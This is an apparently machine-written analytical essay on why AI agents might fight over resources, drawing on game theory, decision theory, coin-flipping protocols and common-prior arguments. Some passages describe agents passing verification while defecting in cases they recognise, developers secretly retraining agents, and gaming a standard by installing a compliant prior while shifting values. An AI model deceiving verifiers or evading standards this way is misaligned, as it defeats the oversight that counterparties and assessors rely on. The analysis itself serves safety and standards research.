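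Kalai and colleagues proved that every two-player game with finitely many actions has a set of commitment devices that can support any outcome giving each player at least its threat point, including the result of a joint lottery. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can refuse to commit and play the original game.

To hold a lottery without a trusted third party, each player picks a random number between 0 and 1 and submits it as part of its device. The devices add the two numbers and use the part after the decimal point to pick the outcome, without doing any randomising of their own. If one side chooses its number at random, the other can't influence the result. In one of the paper's examples, a player who fights while the other gives way gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. If the players choose independently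 and get equal payoffs, they can average at most 3.125 each. A joint coin toss to decide who gives way raises that average to 5.

Devices have to be visible to each other and remain in force, but even then the theorem guarantees only that a peaceful equilibrium exists. In the first-strike example, devices could support any split that gives A between 30 and 70 units, and the agents might choose devices for different splits. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and seller choosing from a large stack of contracts, none of which takes effect unless both sign the same one. Talking beforehand can help the agents agree on a split, and a standard with a bargaining rule could specify which one to use. The theorem also assumes that the players have no private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) confirms that private information restricts what conditional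 commitments can achieve.

### What the procedure does and what verification does

A decision procedure determines how an agent acts on what it knows about its opponent. Verification gives the opponent reason to rely on that behaviour. In the first-strike example, two evidential agents can keep the peace without reading each other's code if they are confident enough that their choices will match. As the last section showed, two causal agents still attack when they can read each other's code, unless their developers can choose programs that keep the peace conditionally.

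Inspecting B's code also gives A different information from what the correlation argument needs. By reading the code, A learns how B's actual program will respond. The correlation argument needs a claim about what B would have done if A had chosen otherwise. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), which extends superrational reasoning to players in different positions, points out that program equilibrium doesn't include such a claim. It doesn't ensure that two identical programs would still have matched if one player had picked a different strategy.

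Duclaux and colleagues proved that inspection adds no stable outcomes if each agent can change what its program does without changing anything the other observes, and neither agent chooses its program at random. In the first-strike example, the only stable outcome is then that both attack. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency let equilibria support more cooperation and made cooperation emerge more often when successful strategies spread through a population.

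Verification has to cover how an agent behaves in a real dispute. If B only tests A on a set of sample cases, A can keep the peace in those cases and attack in any others it can recognise. Nor is it enough for B to check A's code for a label. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament in which many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

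### Objections to relying on correlation and past policies

Causal decision theorists deny that correlation is a reason to act. If A keeps the peace only because doing so would be good evidence about B, it seems to be trying to produce good news instead of good results. The philosopher David Lewis called this "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, question whether managing the news is irrational. They suggest that it can seem natural to judge how well an act would turn out by considering only the possibilities in which the agent performs it, as evidential decision theory does.

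Evidential theorists also point out that their agents end up with 50 while causal agents end up with 30. *Newcomb University* describes a reply to this kind of argument, that a causal agent never had the better outcome available. If B is going to attack anyway, A's only options are 30 and 5, and A chooses 30. Opponents can answer that this defines "available" too narrowly.

An assessor can choose a standard for both agents without settling this dispute. The choice affects how both behave, so even a causal decision theorist should prefer a standard that leads to 50 each over one that leads to 30 each. The objection is stronger when each developer decides separately whether to comply. A developer who follows causal decision theory, and whose choice the other side can't detect, would do better by building an agent that attacks.

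Two agents may also share a theory without being similar enough for their choices to match. Barasz and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore's warning that a rational player has to consider opponents who reason differently. Suppose B is effectively doing the same calculation as A with probability m, and otherwise chooses independently. If an independent B would certainly attack, an evidential A keeps the peace only when m is above 56%. If an independent B would be equally likely to attack or keep the peace, m has to be above 43%. In the interview, Oesterheld notes that it's hard to say how similar two people are, but identical copies of a computer program are common. Agents from different developers fall somewhere in between, and a standard could increase m by specifying how agents should reason about first strikes as well as which theory they should use.

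Critics of updateless reasoning ask why an agent should keep a promise at a loss once it has the benefit. After the power shift, A gives up 500 by honouring the split, and breaking its promise can't make B go back and attack. Defenders reply that an agent willing to break the promise would never have reached this position, because B would have attacked it. Critics can accept this and say it shows only that it is better to be an agent that keeps promises, even if keeping this one is irrational. That concession may be enough for assessing a standard, since developers choose an agent's procedure before disputes arise. But an agent that reconsiders its decision theory after the shift might find the critics persuasive, so the standard has to prevent it from abandoning the procedure then.

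Even if A would never abandon the procedure, its developer could retrain it. If both developers could do this without the other side noticing, the result from Duclaux and colleagues would apply, and two agents tempted to strike first would again attack each other. In the power-shift example, suppose that after the first period there is a fixed chance each period that A's developer replaces it with a version that takes everything. With an even split, B does better by waiting only if that chance is below about 7% per period. If A offers B 60 units a period, that threshold rises to about 11%. A single inspection before the shift can't assure B that the risk is this low. B would need repeated checks that gave it time to respond before A grew stronger, or a safeguard that prevented the developer from changing how A divides the capacity.

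## Checking whether the stakes can be divided or drawn by lot

So far, A and B could divide the 100 units of capacity however they liked. Now suppose the capacity is a single cluster that is useless in parts, perhaps because each agent wants it for a training run that needs every chip at once. Either A or B gets all of it. Each agent expects 30 from a fight, so the one left with nothing would rather fight than concede. The bargaining range still runs from 30 to 70, but the only possible settlements are 0 and 100.

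Suppose the cluster is worth 100 to each agent, and each loses 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Indivisibility then blocks a settlement only if each agent has more than a 20% chance of winning. If A would win 85% of the time, B would expect 15 − 20 = −5 from a fight and would let A have the cluster.

### Why Fearon thought this the weakest cause

Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could make war rational, but he doubted that many stakes are indivisible by nature. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. The parties can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. If an issue has only two outcomes, the parties can alternate between them or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts.

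Fearon's main example is the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns, one ruling for three years and the other for one. Fearon supposed that nobody proposed this, because alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically. If so, the throne was indivisible because of domestic politics, and an explanation of the war has to start with those politics.

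*Dividing the Indivisible* (Young 1994) argues that people usually call a thing indivisible when cutting it up would destroy much of its value. They can often divide the rights to use it instead. For example, after the Second World War, the four occupying powers ran the centre of Vienna through a joint council whose chair rotated among them, whereas a wall eventually divided Berlin.

A and B have similar options. A could take the cluster and give B money or capacity elsewhere, and any payment worth between 30 and 70 would leave both better off than fighting. They could also draw lots, or take turns if neither run is urgent.

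### A fair draw and the agent that loses it

An even draw for the cluster is worth 50 to each agent, compared with 30 from fighting. The agents could also weight the draw, and both do better than by fighting if A's chance of winning is between 30% and 70%. Lotteries therefore restore the whole bargaining range.

Powell made this point generally. A fight over something indivisible is itself a lottery, with damage added, so both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and no damage. This holds even for agents that like risk. If two agents valued a share by its square, they would together need about 110 units to avoid a fight, and there are only 100 to divide. But both would still prefer an even draw for everything, which is worth 0.5 to each, over a fight, which is worth 0.3.

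After the draw, the loser compares 0 with the 30 it expects from a fight, so it fights. The winner then has to fight too, and both again expect 30. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but achieves little if the loser can go to court anyway. He concluded that indivisibility is a commitment problem, which leaves two rationalist causes of war instead of three. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) likewise say that a weighted coin flip would settle an indivisible dispute if the parties could trust each other to honour it.

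Some decision procedures lead the loser to honour the result. Where the procedure doesn't, other arrangements might:

- An outside enforcer could fine an agent more than 30 for fighting after it loses.
- The winner could give the loser other goods worth at least 30.
- Holding the cluster could make it easier to defend. If a challenger would win no more than 20% of the time, the loser has nothing to gain by fighting. But each agent would then want to occupy the cluster before the draw, so a neutral custodian would have to hold it until then.

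Repeated disputes also give the loser a reason to concede. Suppose the agents dispute the cluster in every period, a fight is worth 30 to each, and one refusal to concede leads to a fight in every later period. If they hold a fresh draw each time, a loser gets nothing now and expects 50 per period afterwards, so it concedes if its discount factor is above 0.6. If they alternate instead, the waiting agent knows it will have the cluster next and concedes if its discount factor is above 0.43. Alternation can therefore work with less patient agents, provided that holding the cluster for one period doesn't make the holder harder to dislodge.

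Even then, differences in patience can undermine a timetable. Spaniel and colleagues model wars that take time, during which each side keeps part of the disputed good. An impatient side may fight just to keep its share longer, even if it will probably lose. Both sides would prefer a peaceful handover on the same schedule, but the impatient one would fight when the handover came due.

### How people treat a draw they have lost

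*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people who lose a coin flip concede when nothing binds them to the result. In the experiment, 198 students played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, a pair disputed a prize worth 100 that they could not split, and a coin flip provisionally gave it to one player. If either player refused the result, both spent money on a contest for the prize, and each player's chance of winning was proportional to their spending.

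In theory the contest is worth 25 to each player, so a loser who cares only about money should always refuse the flip. Many did not:

| How the flip came about | Pairs that used the flip | Losers who accepted it | Pairs that avoided conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed on every pair | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Both players chose it, at no cost | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Both players chose it and paid 5 each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

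Kimbrough and colleagues suggest that the fee deterred players who did not intend to accept a loss and encouraged the others to reciprocate. But the fee also deterred most pairs, so conflict was more common overall. The results give some reason to expect restraint from people who meet repeatedly, but less reason to expect it from a causal agent. Everyone knew which round was the last, and a causal agent that reasoned backwards from it would refuse to accept any loss.

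Outside the laboratory, lotteries are rare when the stakes are high, which Young attributes to risk aversion. Risk aversion can explain why people prefer compensation to a lottery, but not why they would prefer a war, which is also a gamble. Resentment at losing a draw may matter more. When India and Pakistan divided government property in 1947, a British officer tossed a coin for the viceroy's carriages, and India won the gold-trimmed set. One ceremonial horn remained, and the officer kept it himself because he feared how Pakistan's representative would take a second loss.

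### Objections to Powell's reduction

Powell assumes that the parties can hold a lottery. Clifton lists "indivisibility and inability to randomize" separately from the inability to commit, because an agent that can commit to any plan may still lack a random draw that both sides trust.

The running example shows how much the agents could lose from this. Suppose each agent can only randomise privately over whether to claim the cluster. If both claim it they fight, and if neither does it stands idle. When each claims it with probability s, each agent's expected payoff is 100s(1 − s) + 30s². This is highest at s = 5/7, where it is about 36, compared with 50 under a joint draw. At that s, the agents still fight about half the time, although both can commit perfectly. Cooper and colleagues make the same distinction between payoffs that players can reach by independent choices and payoffs that require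 correlated ones.

Goddard's *Constructing Indivisibility* (2009) raises a different objection from political science, that rational-choice theories assume the problem away although indivisibility can be a social reality. It argues that leaders choose how to justify a claim to territory for tactical reasons, and that some justifications then leave them unable to recognise the other side's claim as legitimate. *Uncommon Ground* (2006) makes the same argument and names Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir as places where indivisible territory underlies much of the conflict.

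Powell replied that such research may explain why states bargain harder over some issues, but that a lottery both sides prefer to war still exists. This is true if the parties care only about who gets the good and how much damage they suffer. But if each agent finds it k units worse to concede the cluster peacefully than to lose it in a fight, an even draw is worth 50 − k/2 to each, and both prefer to fight when k is above 40. A promise to honour the draw would not help in that case, because neither agent would agree to hold the draw.

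The reduction also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. Two agents that each expect to win a war 80% of the time can't agree on drawing lots, just as they couldn't agree on a division, because their beliefs about the odds conflict.

Powell's reduction of indivisible stakes to a commitment problem applies fully if the agents can run a trusted draw, agree on the odds and don't mind how they lose. An assessor has to check each condition separately, because a standard that solves the commitment problem doesn't guarantee any of them.

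### Generating a draw that neither agent controls

Two programs that distrust each other can make a random choice without a referee. The idea goes back to the cryptographer Manuel Blum. For an even draw, the agents could proceed as follows:

1. A picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends B a sealed version of it. The seal is a cryptographic commitment, which hides the number from B but prevents A from changing it.
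2. B picks its own number from 0 to 99 and sends it to A openly.
3. A opens the seal.
4. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. A gets the cluster if the result is below 50, and otherwise B gets it.

This works like the joint lottery that Kalai and colleagues built into commitment devices, where the result is fair as long as one side picks its number at random. Without the seal, B could choose its number after seeing A's, because the agents send their numbers in turn. To give A a 65% chance, they would replace 50 with 65.

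The weak point is step 3, where A learns the result before B and can refuse to open the seal. If B responded to a refusal by tossing its own coin, A could open the seal only when it had won, and would then get the cluster 75% of the time.

*On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2021) reviews how far longer protocols can reduce this advantage. Richard Cleve proved that if the honest side must always produce a result, a cheater can bias any protocol of r rounds by on the order of 1/r. Later researchers built a protocol that reaches this limit. Ignoring constant factors, 100 rounds of it would leave a bias of about one percentage point, while an older protocol that needs simpler cryptography would leave about ten percentage points.

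A and B have an easier remedy, because each is known to want the cluster. They can agree that an agent that stops forfeits the draw. A can still bias the result by stopping, but only in B's favour. The rule needs a reliable record of who stopped, since B might otherwise falsely claim that A never opened the seal. It also needs a time limit that allows for a broken connection.

*An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) notes that the bias can be negligible if the honest side may also stop when the other does. This is less useful here because if both stop, the agents have no result and fight. If A sees that it has lost, it gets 30 by stopping instead of 0, so it has the same reason to back out as a loser after the draw.

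Agents that simulate each other could instead read a shared sequence of random numbers. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed can also detect and punish a simulated opponent's use of a private source of randomness.

### Stakes that AI agents might dispute

Few things that AI agents might fight over are indivisible in every respect, but the methods don't suit all of them equally.

| Stakes | Would time-sharing work? | Would compensation work? | Would a draw work? |
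|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster that is useless in parts | Yes, if neither agent's work is urgent | Yes, if the winner has money or other capacity | Yes, if the loser concedes |
| Sole control of a system, such as a power grid's software | Only if the agent in control can't lock the other out | Yes, if the winner can't use its control to stop paying | Yes, if control passes to the winner automatically |
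| The goals given to a successor | Rarely, because the successor may resist a change of goals | Yes, if the successor also does some work for the loser | Yes, if the loser can't interfere before the successor starts |
| A single irreversible decision | No | Yes, through concessions on other matters | Yes, if the decision follows at once |

Control that seems indivisible can often be divided. Each agent could hold some of the permissions, and dangerous actions could require both agents' signatures, which is the kind of division of rights Young recommends. If control would also give its holder a lasting military advantage, the commitment problem described earlier returns, and compensation in instalments would be worth little.

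A successor's goals may be divisible too. Clifton suggests that two AIs could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If one wants medical research and the other wants faster shipping, the successor can use half its capacity for each. If they want opposite things done with the same object, the successor may have to choose between them.

A draw over goals has an advantage over a draw for a cluster because the loser need not learn the result while it could still fight with some chance of success. The program that builds the successor could make the draw and keep the result secret until the successor is running. Both agents would have to verify this program beforehand, and neither could correct a mistake afterwards.

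### What each strength of standard adds

A rule-only standard helps if its decision theory leads a loser to honour the draw and the other agent can verify this. But it doesn't set the odds of the draw. If A and B each insisted on a 70% chance of winning, they would fight over the odds as they might have fought over shares.

A standard with a bargaining rule can specify the method, the odds and the penalty for stopping. It might require agents to try compensation first, then alternation, then drawing lots. For compensation, it could use the children's rule that one cuts the cake and the other chooses. A would name a price, and B would either take the cluster and pay A that price or let A have the cluster and receive the price from A. Young describes a similar rule from the Law of the Sea negotiations, under which a mining company had to prepare two sites and let an international enterprise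 pick one.

The rule could set the odds of the draw to match each agent's chance of winning a fight. Each would then expect 20 more than from fighting, because it avoids 20 in damage. An even draw, like an even split, would fail if both knew that A was much stronger. If only A knew its strength, it would have the same reason to exaggerate it as when dividing capacity. A full standard leads agents with the same evidence to the same odds, but it gives the loser no further reason to concede.

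Finally, suppose that nothing can compensate A for losing the cluster and that A needs it all the time, which also rules out time-sharing. Drawing lots can still work, because a fight also gives A only a chance of keeping the cluster, and drawing lots can offer the same chance without the damage. If A still refuses, either it thinks its chance of winning a fight is higher than the chance it is offered, or it objects to conceding at all. Better evidence might correct A's estimate, but the objection is part of A's values, which none of the three strengths of standard changes.

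## Checking whether the agents start from the same prior beliefs

Suppose A and B can divide the capacity, would honour a deal, and have shown each other everything they know about their strength. They can still disagree about who would win a fight, because two agents that start from different prior beliefs can reach different estimates from the same evidence.

### How Fearon excludes honest disagreement

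Fearon considered three reasons why two states might both expect to win a war. Emotion may bias their leaders, their analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or each side may have private information. He counted only private information as a rationalist explanation, following the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should hold the same beliefs about it. Fearon attributed analysts' different conclusions from the same facts to bounded rationality, meaning a limited ability to cope with complexity.

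Harsanyi's view, known as the common-prior assumption, is that rational agents all start from the same prior and their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two such agents cannot "agree to disagree". If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on, the estimates must be equal.

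For example, suppose one of two agents, A and B, is stronger and would win 90% of fights between them. Both start out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be the stronger one. Each has privately run a test that identifies the stronger agent 80% of the time, and each test favoured the agent that ran it.

1. A thinks it is 80% likely to be the stronger agent, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. B reasons the same way about itself. With a fight costing each of them 20, each needs 54 of the 100 units, and no division satisfies both.
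2. The agents then tell each other their estimates. Only a favourable test could have led A to 74%, so B can work out what A's test showed, and A can do the same for B.
3. The two tests cancel out. Both agents now put A's chance at 50%, and each will settle for 30 units or more.

The agents only had to exchange honest estimates, because a shared prior let each infer the evidence behind the other's estimate.

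### What different priors do to the bargaining range

Now suppose there are no private tests, and A puts its own chance of winning at 80% while B puts its own at 70%. A expects 80 − 20 = 60 units from a fight, and B expects 70 − 20 = 50. To settle, they would need 110 units between them, but there are only 100, so they fight. Announcing their estimates doesn't help, because B's 70% comes from B's prior beliefs and tells A nothing about who would win.

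In general, let p be A's estimate of its own chance and r be B's estimate of its own chance, with the good again of size 1. A needs at least p − c_A and B needs at least r − c_B. A settlement that both prefer to fighting exists only if

p + r − 1 < c_A + c_B.

The left side measures how far the two estimates overlap (0.5 in the example), and the right side is the combined cost of fighting (0.4). If both agents were pessimistic, the left side would be negative and the bargaining range would be wider than usual.

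Agents therefore don't need identical beliefs to avoid fighting. If a fight costs each agent 20 units, they can still reach a deal with an overlap of up to 40 percentage points. If it costs each only 2 units, as a cyberattack might, an overlap of more than 4 points would leave no deal that both would accept.

Shared evidence can reduce the disagreement, but not always quickly. Suppose A starts 87.5% sure that it is the stronger agent, while B thinks there is only a 25% chance that A is stronger. If the stronger agent again wins 90% of fights, these priors produce the 80% and 70% estimates that A and B have of their own chances of winning. The agents then run tests with the same 80% reliability, but this time both see every result.

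| Shared evidence | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Units they need in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 110 |
| One test favouring A | 87% | 44% | 91.5 |
| One test favouring B | 61% | 84% | 104.8 |
| Two tests favouring B | 34% | 88% | 82.7 |

One test is enough to make a deal possible if it favours A, but not if it favours B. With enough tests, the agents' beliefs would become close whatever their priors, provided neither had ruled out the truth from the start. Differing priors are therefore most dangerous when evidence is scarce, as it would be before the first serious fight between two new kinds of system.

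### Should theorists allow different priors?

Political scientists have argued over whether different priors can explain war. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, built a model in which two nations bargain while they fight, and the fortunes of war follow a random walk. The nations have different priors about which of them would win if they fought to the end. In the model, later disputes are less likely to lead to armed conflict after a long war than after a short one. This makes sense if fighting is a destructive way of collecting the shared evidence in the table above.

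Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that Smith and Stam did not need to give up the common prior. Smith and Stam wanted to allow for countries that see the same event and draw different conclusions from it. Fey and Ramsay showed that this can also happen under a common prior if the countries have different background information.

In one of their examples, there are six equally likely states of the world, and country A wins a war in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. Country A can tell only that the state is 2, 5 or 6, and country B only that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one third. Both countries then learn that the state is not 3. A had already ruled that out, so its estimate stays at one third. B has only states 2 and 5 left and raises its estimate to one half, so the same news has made their beliefs diverge.

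Fey and Ramsay also thought that different priors explain too little. In their view, saying that nations fight because they have different priors is much like saying that they fight because they like to. They asked what different priors could be if not differences in information, since education, culture and life experience are all sources of information. Smith and Stam replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006) that their approach was a useful way to study how rational actors who disagree might settle their differences through war.

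Fey and Ramsay's question is easier to answer for software than for countries. A developer can write a prior into an agent directly, or produce one unintentionally through the design of a neural network and the way it learns. Two agents can therefore draw different conclusions even after sharing all their data with each other. When two agents disagree, an assessor should still follow Fey and Ramsay's advice and look for undisclosed information before blaming their priors, because the two causes have different remedies.

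### Can two optimists rationally go to war?

Geoffrey Blainey's idea that wars begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength is known as the mutual optimism explanation. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that this explanation fails if the two sides share a prior, even if they never tell each other their estimates. They illustrated this with a bet between two players who each roll a die and see only their own number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree to it. Each player then pays a small fee, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other.

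1. A player who considers only their own die would bet on a 4, 5 or 6.
2. An opponent who agrees to bet must then have at least a 4. A player with a 4 can't do better than tie, and so should decline.
3. An opponent who still agrees must have a 5 or 6, so a player with a 5 should decline as well.
4. That leaves players with a 6, who can only tie with each other and would pay the fee for nothing. Nobody bets.

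Fey and Ramsay proved a similar result for war. They assumed that the two sides share a prior and that either side can avoid war by choosing a negotiated settlement. War then never occurs in equilibrium, because an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that the opponent is strong. The result also holds for leaders with some common failings, such as ignoring bad news.

This reasoning fails when priors differ. In the example with estimates of 80% and 70%, A already knows that B is confident and thinks B is mistaken, so B's willingness to fight doesn't make A more cautious. Fey and Ramsay accepted that sufficiently different priors could lead to war in their model. They also proved that any finite game between rational players with different priors is strategically equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. An assessor therefore gains little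 by asking whether disagreeing agents are fully rational, because the danger is the same whether or not they are.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) defended Blainey's idea even for sides that share a prior. They objected that Fey and Ramsay's model lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight than accept the terms. In the more usual model, one side makes an offer and the other can respond with war.

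In the earlier example of private strength, each agent loses 20 units if they fight, whoever wins. B could offer A 60 units, which A always accepts, or nothing, which only a weak A accepts. Slantchev and Tarar's formula implies that B risks offering nothing when it puts the chance that A is strong below 60%. The agents then fight exactly when B is optimistic in this sense and A is strong, and they settle if either is pessimistic.

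Fey and Ramsay had anticipated an example of this kind and replied that once A rejects the offer, B knows that A is strong and would want to use a hotline to make a better offer. Slantchev and Tarar answered that B may still be too optimistic to offer enough if A could have more than two levels of strength. They also showed that if B could always prolong the talks and so prevent A from attacking, B would never have to concede anything, and A would be stuck with a status quo it liked less than war.

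Which side of the dispute applies to AI agents depends on whether one agent can start a fight without the other's consent. An agent that can launch a cyberattack usually can, so Slantchev and Tarar's model is the better guide in that case. A shared prior then doesn't prevent war while either agent's strength is private information. If both agents disclose everything they know, a shared prior leads them to the same estimate of how a war would go, which rules out mutual optimism.

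### The prior selection problem

An agent can also be wrong about what the other agent believes. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, pointed out that standard game theory assumes a common prior over each player's private information. AI agents from different developers have no reason to share one unless the developers coordinate. They may not know each other's priors.

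In Clifton's example, a threatener demands resources from a target and claims it has committed to doing something terrible if the target refuses. The claim may or may not be true. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the threatener. Suppose the target loses 30 by yielding and 100 if the threatener carries out the threat.

1. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability q, it expects to lose 100q by refusing. It yields when q is at least 30%.
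2. The threatener believes that the target's estimate is 50%. It expects the target to yield, so it commits itself to the threat.
3. The target's estimate is actually 20%. It expects to lose 20 by refusing and 30 by yielding, so it refuses.
4. The threatener carries out the threat, and both agents end up with their worst outcome.

If both agents had started from the 20% estimate, the threatener would have expected a refusal and made no commitment. If both had started from 50%, the target would have yielded. A common prior therefore keeps the threatener from carrying out threats, but it doesn't protect the target from extortion.

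In this example, knowing the target's prior would be enough for the threatener, even if its own were different. But when A and B disagree about the capacity, they may fight even if they know each other's priors perfectly. So verifying the other agent's prior would prevent disasters caused by misjudging that agent, but only similar priors or more evidence would resolve an open disagreement about who would win.

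Letting agents know each other's priors has the drawback of rewarding developers who choose priors strategically. A developer could openly give a target agent a very low prior that threats are real, so that nobody would gain by threatening it. A rival could give its threatener a prior under which all targets yield. If both did so, the threatener would commit to its threat regardless of what it could see of the target, and the target would refuse to yield.

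### Agreeing on a prior

Clifton suggested several remedies that require different amounts of cooperation. The developers could build a single agent together. They could build separate agents whose learning methods always lead to the same beliefs from public information, which is close to what a full standard does. Or they could let the agents think differently most of the time, but agree on a method for setting a common prior when a dispute might become destructive.

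The simplest such method is to average the agents' reported estimates, but Clifton warned that this encourages lying. Suppose the threatener honestly reports 50% and the target honestly reports 20%. The average is 35%, which is high enough for the target to yield. If the target reports 5% instead, the average falls to 27.5%, and the threatener expects a refusal. The threatener, in turn, has an incentive to overstate its estimate.

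Clifton's alternative is for the agents to agree in advance on a loss function, a formula that scores how badly an estimate fits data they have both seen. They then use the estimate with the lowest loss, whatever they privately believe. Suppose both have records of 40 cases in which a target refused a similar threat, and the threatener carried it out in 10 of them. If the loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome in each case, counting 1 for a threat carried out and 0 otherwise, the estimate with the lowest loss is 25%. The target would refuse at that estimate, so the threatener doesn't commit.

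Under this method, neither agent has to reveal its beliefs or change how it learns. But somebody has to decide which past cases count as similar, and each side will favour the cases that help it. If there are no relevant cases, every estimate fits equally well, and the developers still have to choose a starting value. Clifton left open how two agents in a particular dispute would decide whether to use such a mechanism.

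Choosing that starting value may be unavoidably arbitrary. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considered a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, which treats the history of the world as the output of a computer running a random program. The prior still depends on which computer one imagines, because a history that is simple to produce on one may be complicated on another. A standard would have to make such choices explicitly, and developers would probably argue for whichever choice made their own agents look strong.

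### Agreeing on a model of the dispute

Besides disagreeing about a single probability, agents may model the whole dispute differently, including which actions are available and what each outcome is worth. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposed that agents first agree on a common model and then use it to reach a settlement.

Clifton simulated this with a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, and both do badly if both stand firm. Each agent saw the true payoffs with random errors added. By default, each chose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff according to the payoffs it saw. The errors sometimes led the agents to choose different equilibria, and as a result both stood firm a quarter of the time.

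With collaborative game specification, the agents proceeded differently:

1. Each agent reported its version of the payoffs, possibly altered in its own favour.
2. Each compared the two reports and refused to continue if they were too far apart, because a large gap suggested that the other was lying.
3. If neither refused, they averaged the reports and played the best equilibrium of the averaged game.

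Clifton ran 1,000 replicates and tried four levels of distortion for each agent, from none to a fixed maximum. Clifton treated the choice of distortion as a game between the agents' developers and found a single equilibrium. Agents that reach the last step always play the same equilibrium of the same game, so they can't clash. But the threat of refusal discourages lying only if agents sometimes carry it out, so in equilibrium they sometimes fail to agree on a model.

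Clifton emphasised that the simulation is a toy model. It assumes that both developers train their agents on the same range of situations and that the agents later face situations from that range. The developers still have to choose among equilibria and priors. Clifton also warned that agents could agree on a model that is dangerously wrong. For example, two agents might wrongly agree that false alarms about a nuclear launch are very rare, and then put their weapons on hair-trigger alert.

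### Treating probabilities as degrees of caring

Some supporters of merging AIs have argued that agents can always make their priors identical by redescribing their values. The argument relies on an interpretation that Dai favoured in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, in which all possible worlds are real and the probability of a world measures how much an agent cares about it. An agent calculates expected value by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value, so one can halve an outcome's probability and double its value without changing any decision.

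Applied to A and B, this means giving both a prior of 50% that A would win.

1. A used to put this probability at 80%. To leave its decisions unchanged, it must care 1.6 times as much as before about what happens in worlds where A would win, and 0.4 times as much about worlds where B would win.
2. The prize is then worth 0.5 × 1.6 × 100 = 80 to A before costs. The cost of fighting is still 0.5 × 1.6 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 = 20, so a fight is still worth 60.
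3. B cares 1.4 times as much as before about worlds where B would win and 0.6 times as much about the others. A fight is still worth 0.5 × 1.4 × 100 − 20 = 50 to B.

The agents now have the same prior, but together they still need 110 units. Redescribing them has only moved their disagreement from their beliefs to their values.

A full standard requires a particular prior but leaves the agent's values free, which creates a loophole. A developer could install the required prior and then make the agent care more about worlds in which it is strong. The agent would comply with the standard and behave exactly as it did with its old prior. An assessor therefore has to ask for the agent's probabilities and also check whether it values the same outcome differently depending on facts about who would win.

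One reader of Dai's post asked why, if a prior is only a matter of how much we care about each possible world, we shouldn't care only about the worlds in which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people don't care only about those worlds, and that they can't choose their preferences just because other preferences would be more comfortable. But a developer can choose an AI agent's preferences before building it.

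### Betting on who is right

The redescription suggests a deal that neither agent would otherwise consider. If A cares mainly about worlds in which A is strong, and B mainly about worlds in which B is strong, each would willingly give up capacity in the worlds it cares less about. If we describe the agents as differing in their beliefs instead, this deal is a bet.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what such bets imply for a machine that acts for two parties with different beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, which their robot will divide. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

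An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, even though the colour matters only because they disagree about it.

Harsanyi proved that when the parties share a prior, a policy that can't be improved for one without hurting the other maximises a fixed weighted sum of their values. Critch and Russell proved that when the priors differ, the weights must shift over time towards whichever party better predicted what the machine observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, because she thought red nine times as likely as he did. Giving her the whole cake, which she values at 30, then yields a weighted sum of 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it yields 20.

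If A and B merged into one system with fixed weights, as some supporters of merging imagine, both would think a better arrangement was available. With shifting weights, an agent that predicted badly could lose almost all its influence.

But Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the two colours are really equally likely, each gets an average of 15 from the bet, compared with 20 from the even split. With a common prior, they would have had no reason to bet. Critch and Russell also assumed that the parties know each other's priors, have finished learning from each other's opinions, and fix the machine's policy in advance. The policy has to be fixed because Alice would take back control after seeing a green cake if she could.

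### Letting a simulated contest decide

A and B could bet on who would win a fight by running a realistic simulation of it and giving the winner all 100 units. The simulation uses almost no resources, so A expects 80 units from it, compared with 60 from a real fight, and B expects 70 rather than 50. Both should therefore agree to the simulation, even though they could not agree on any division of the units.

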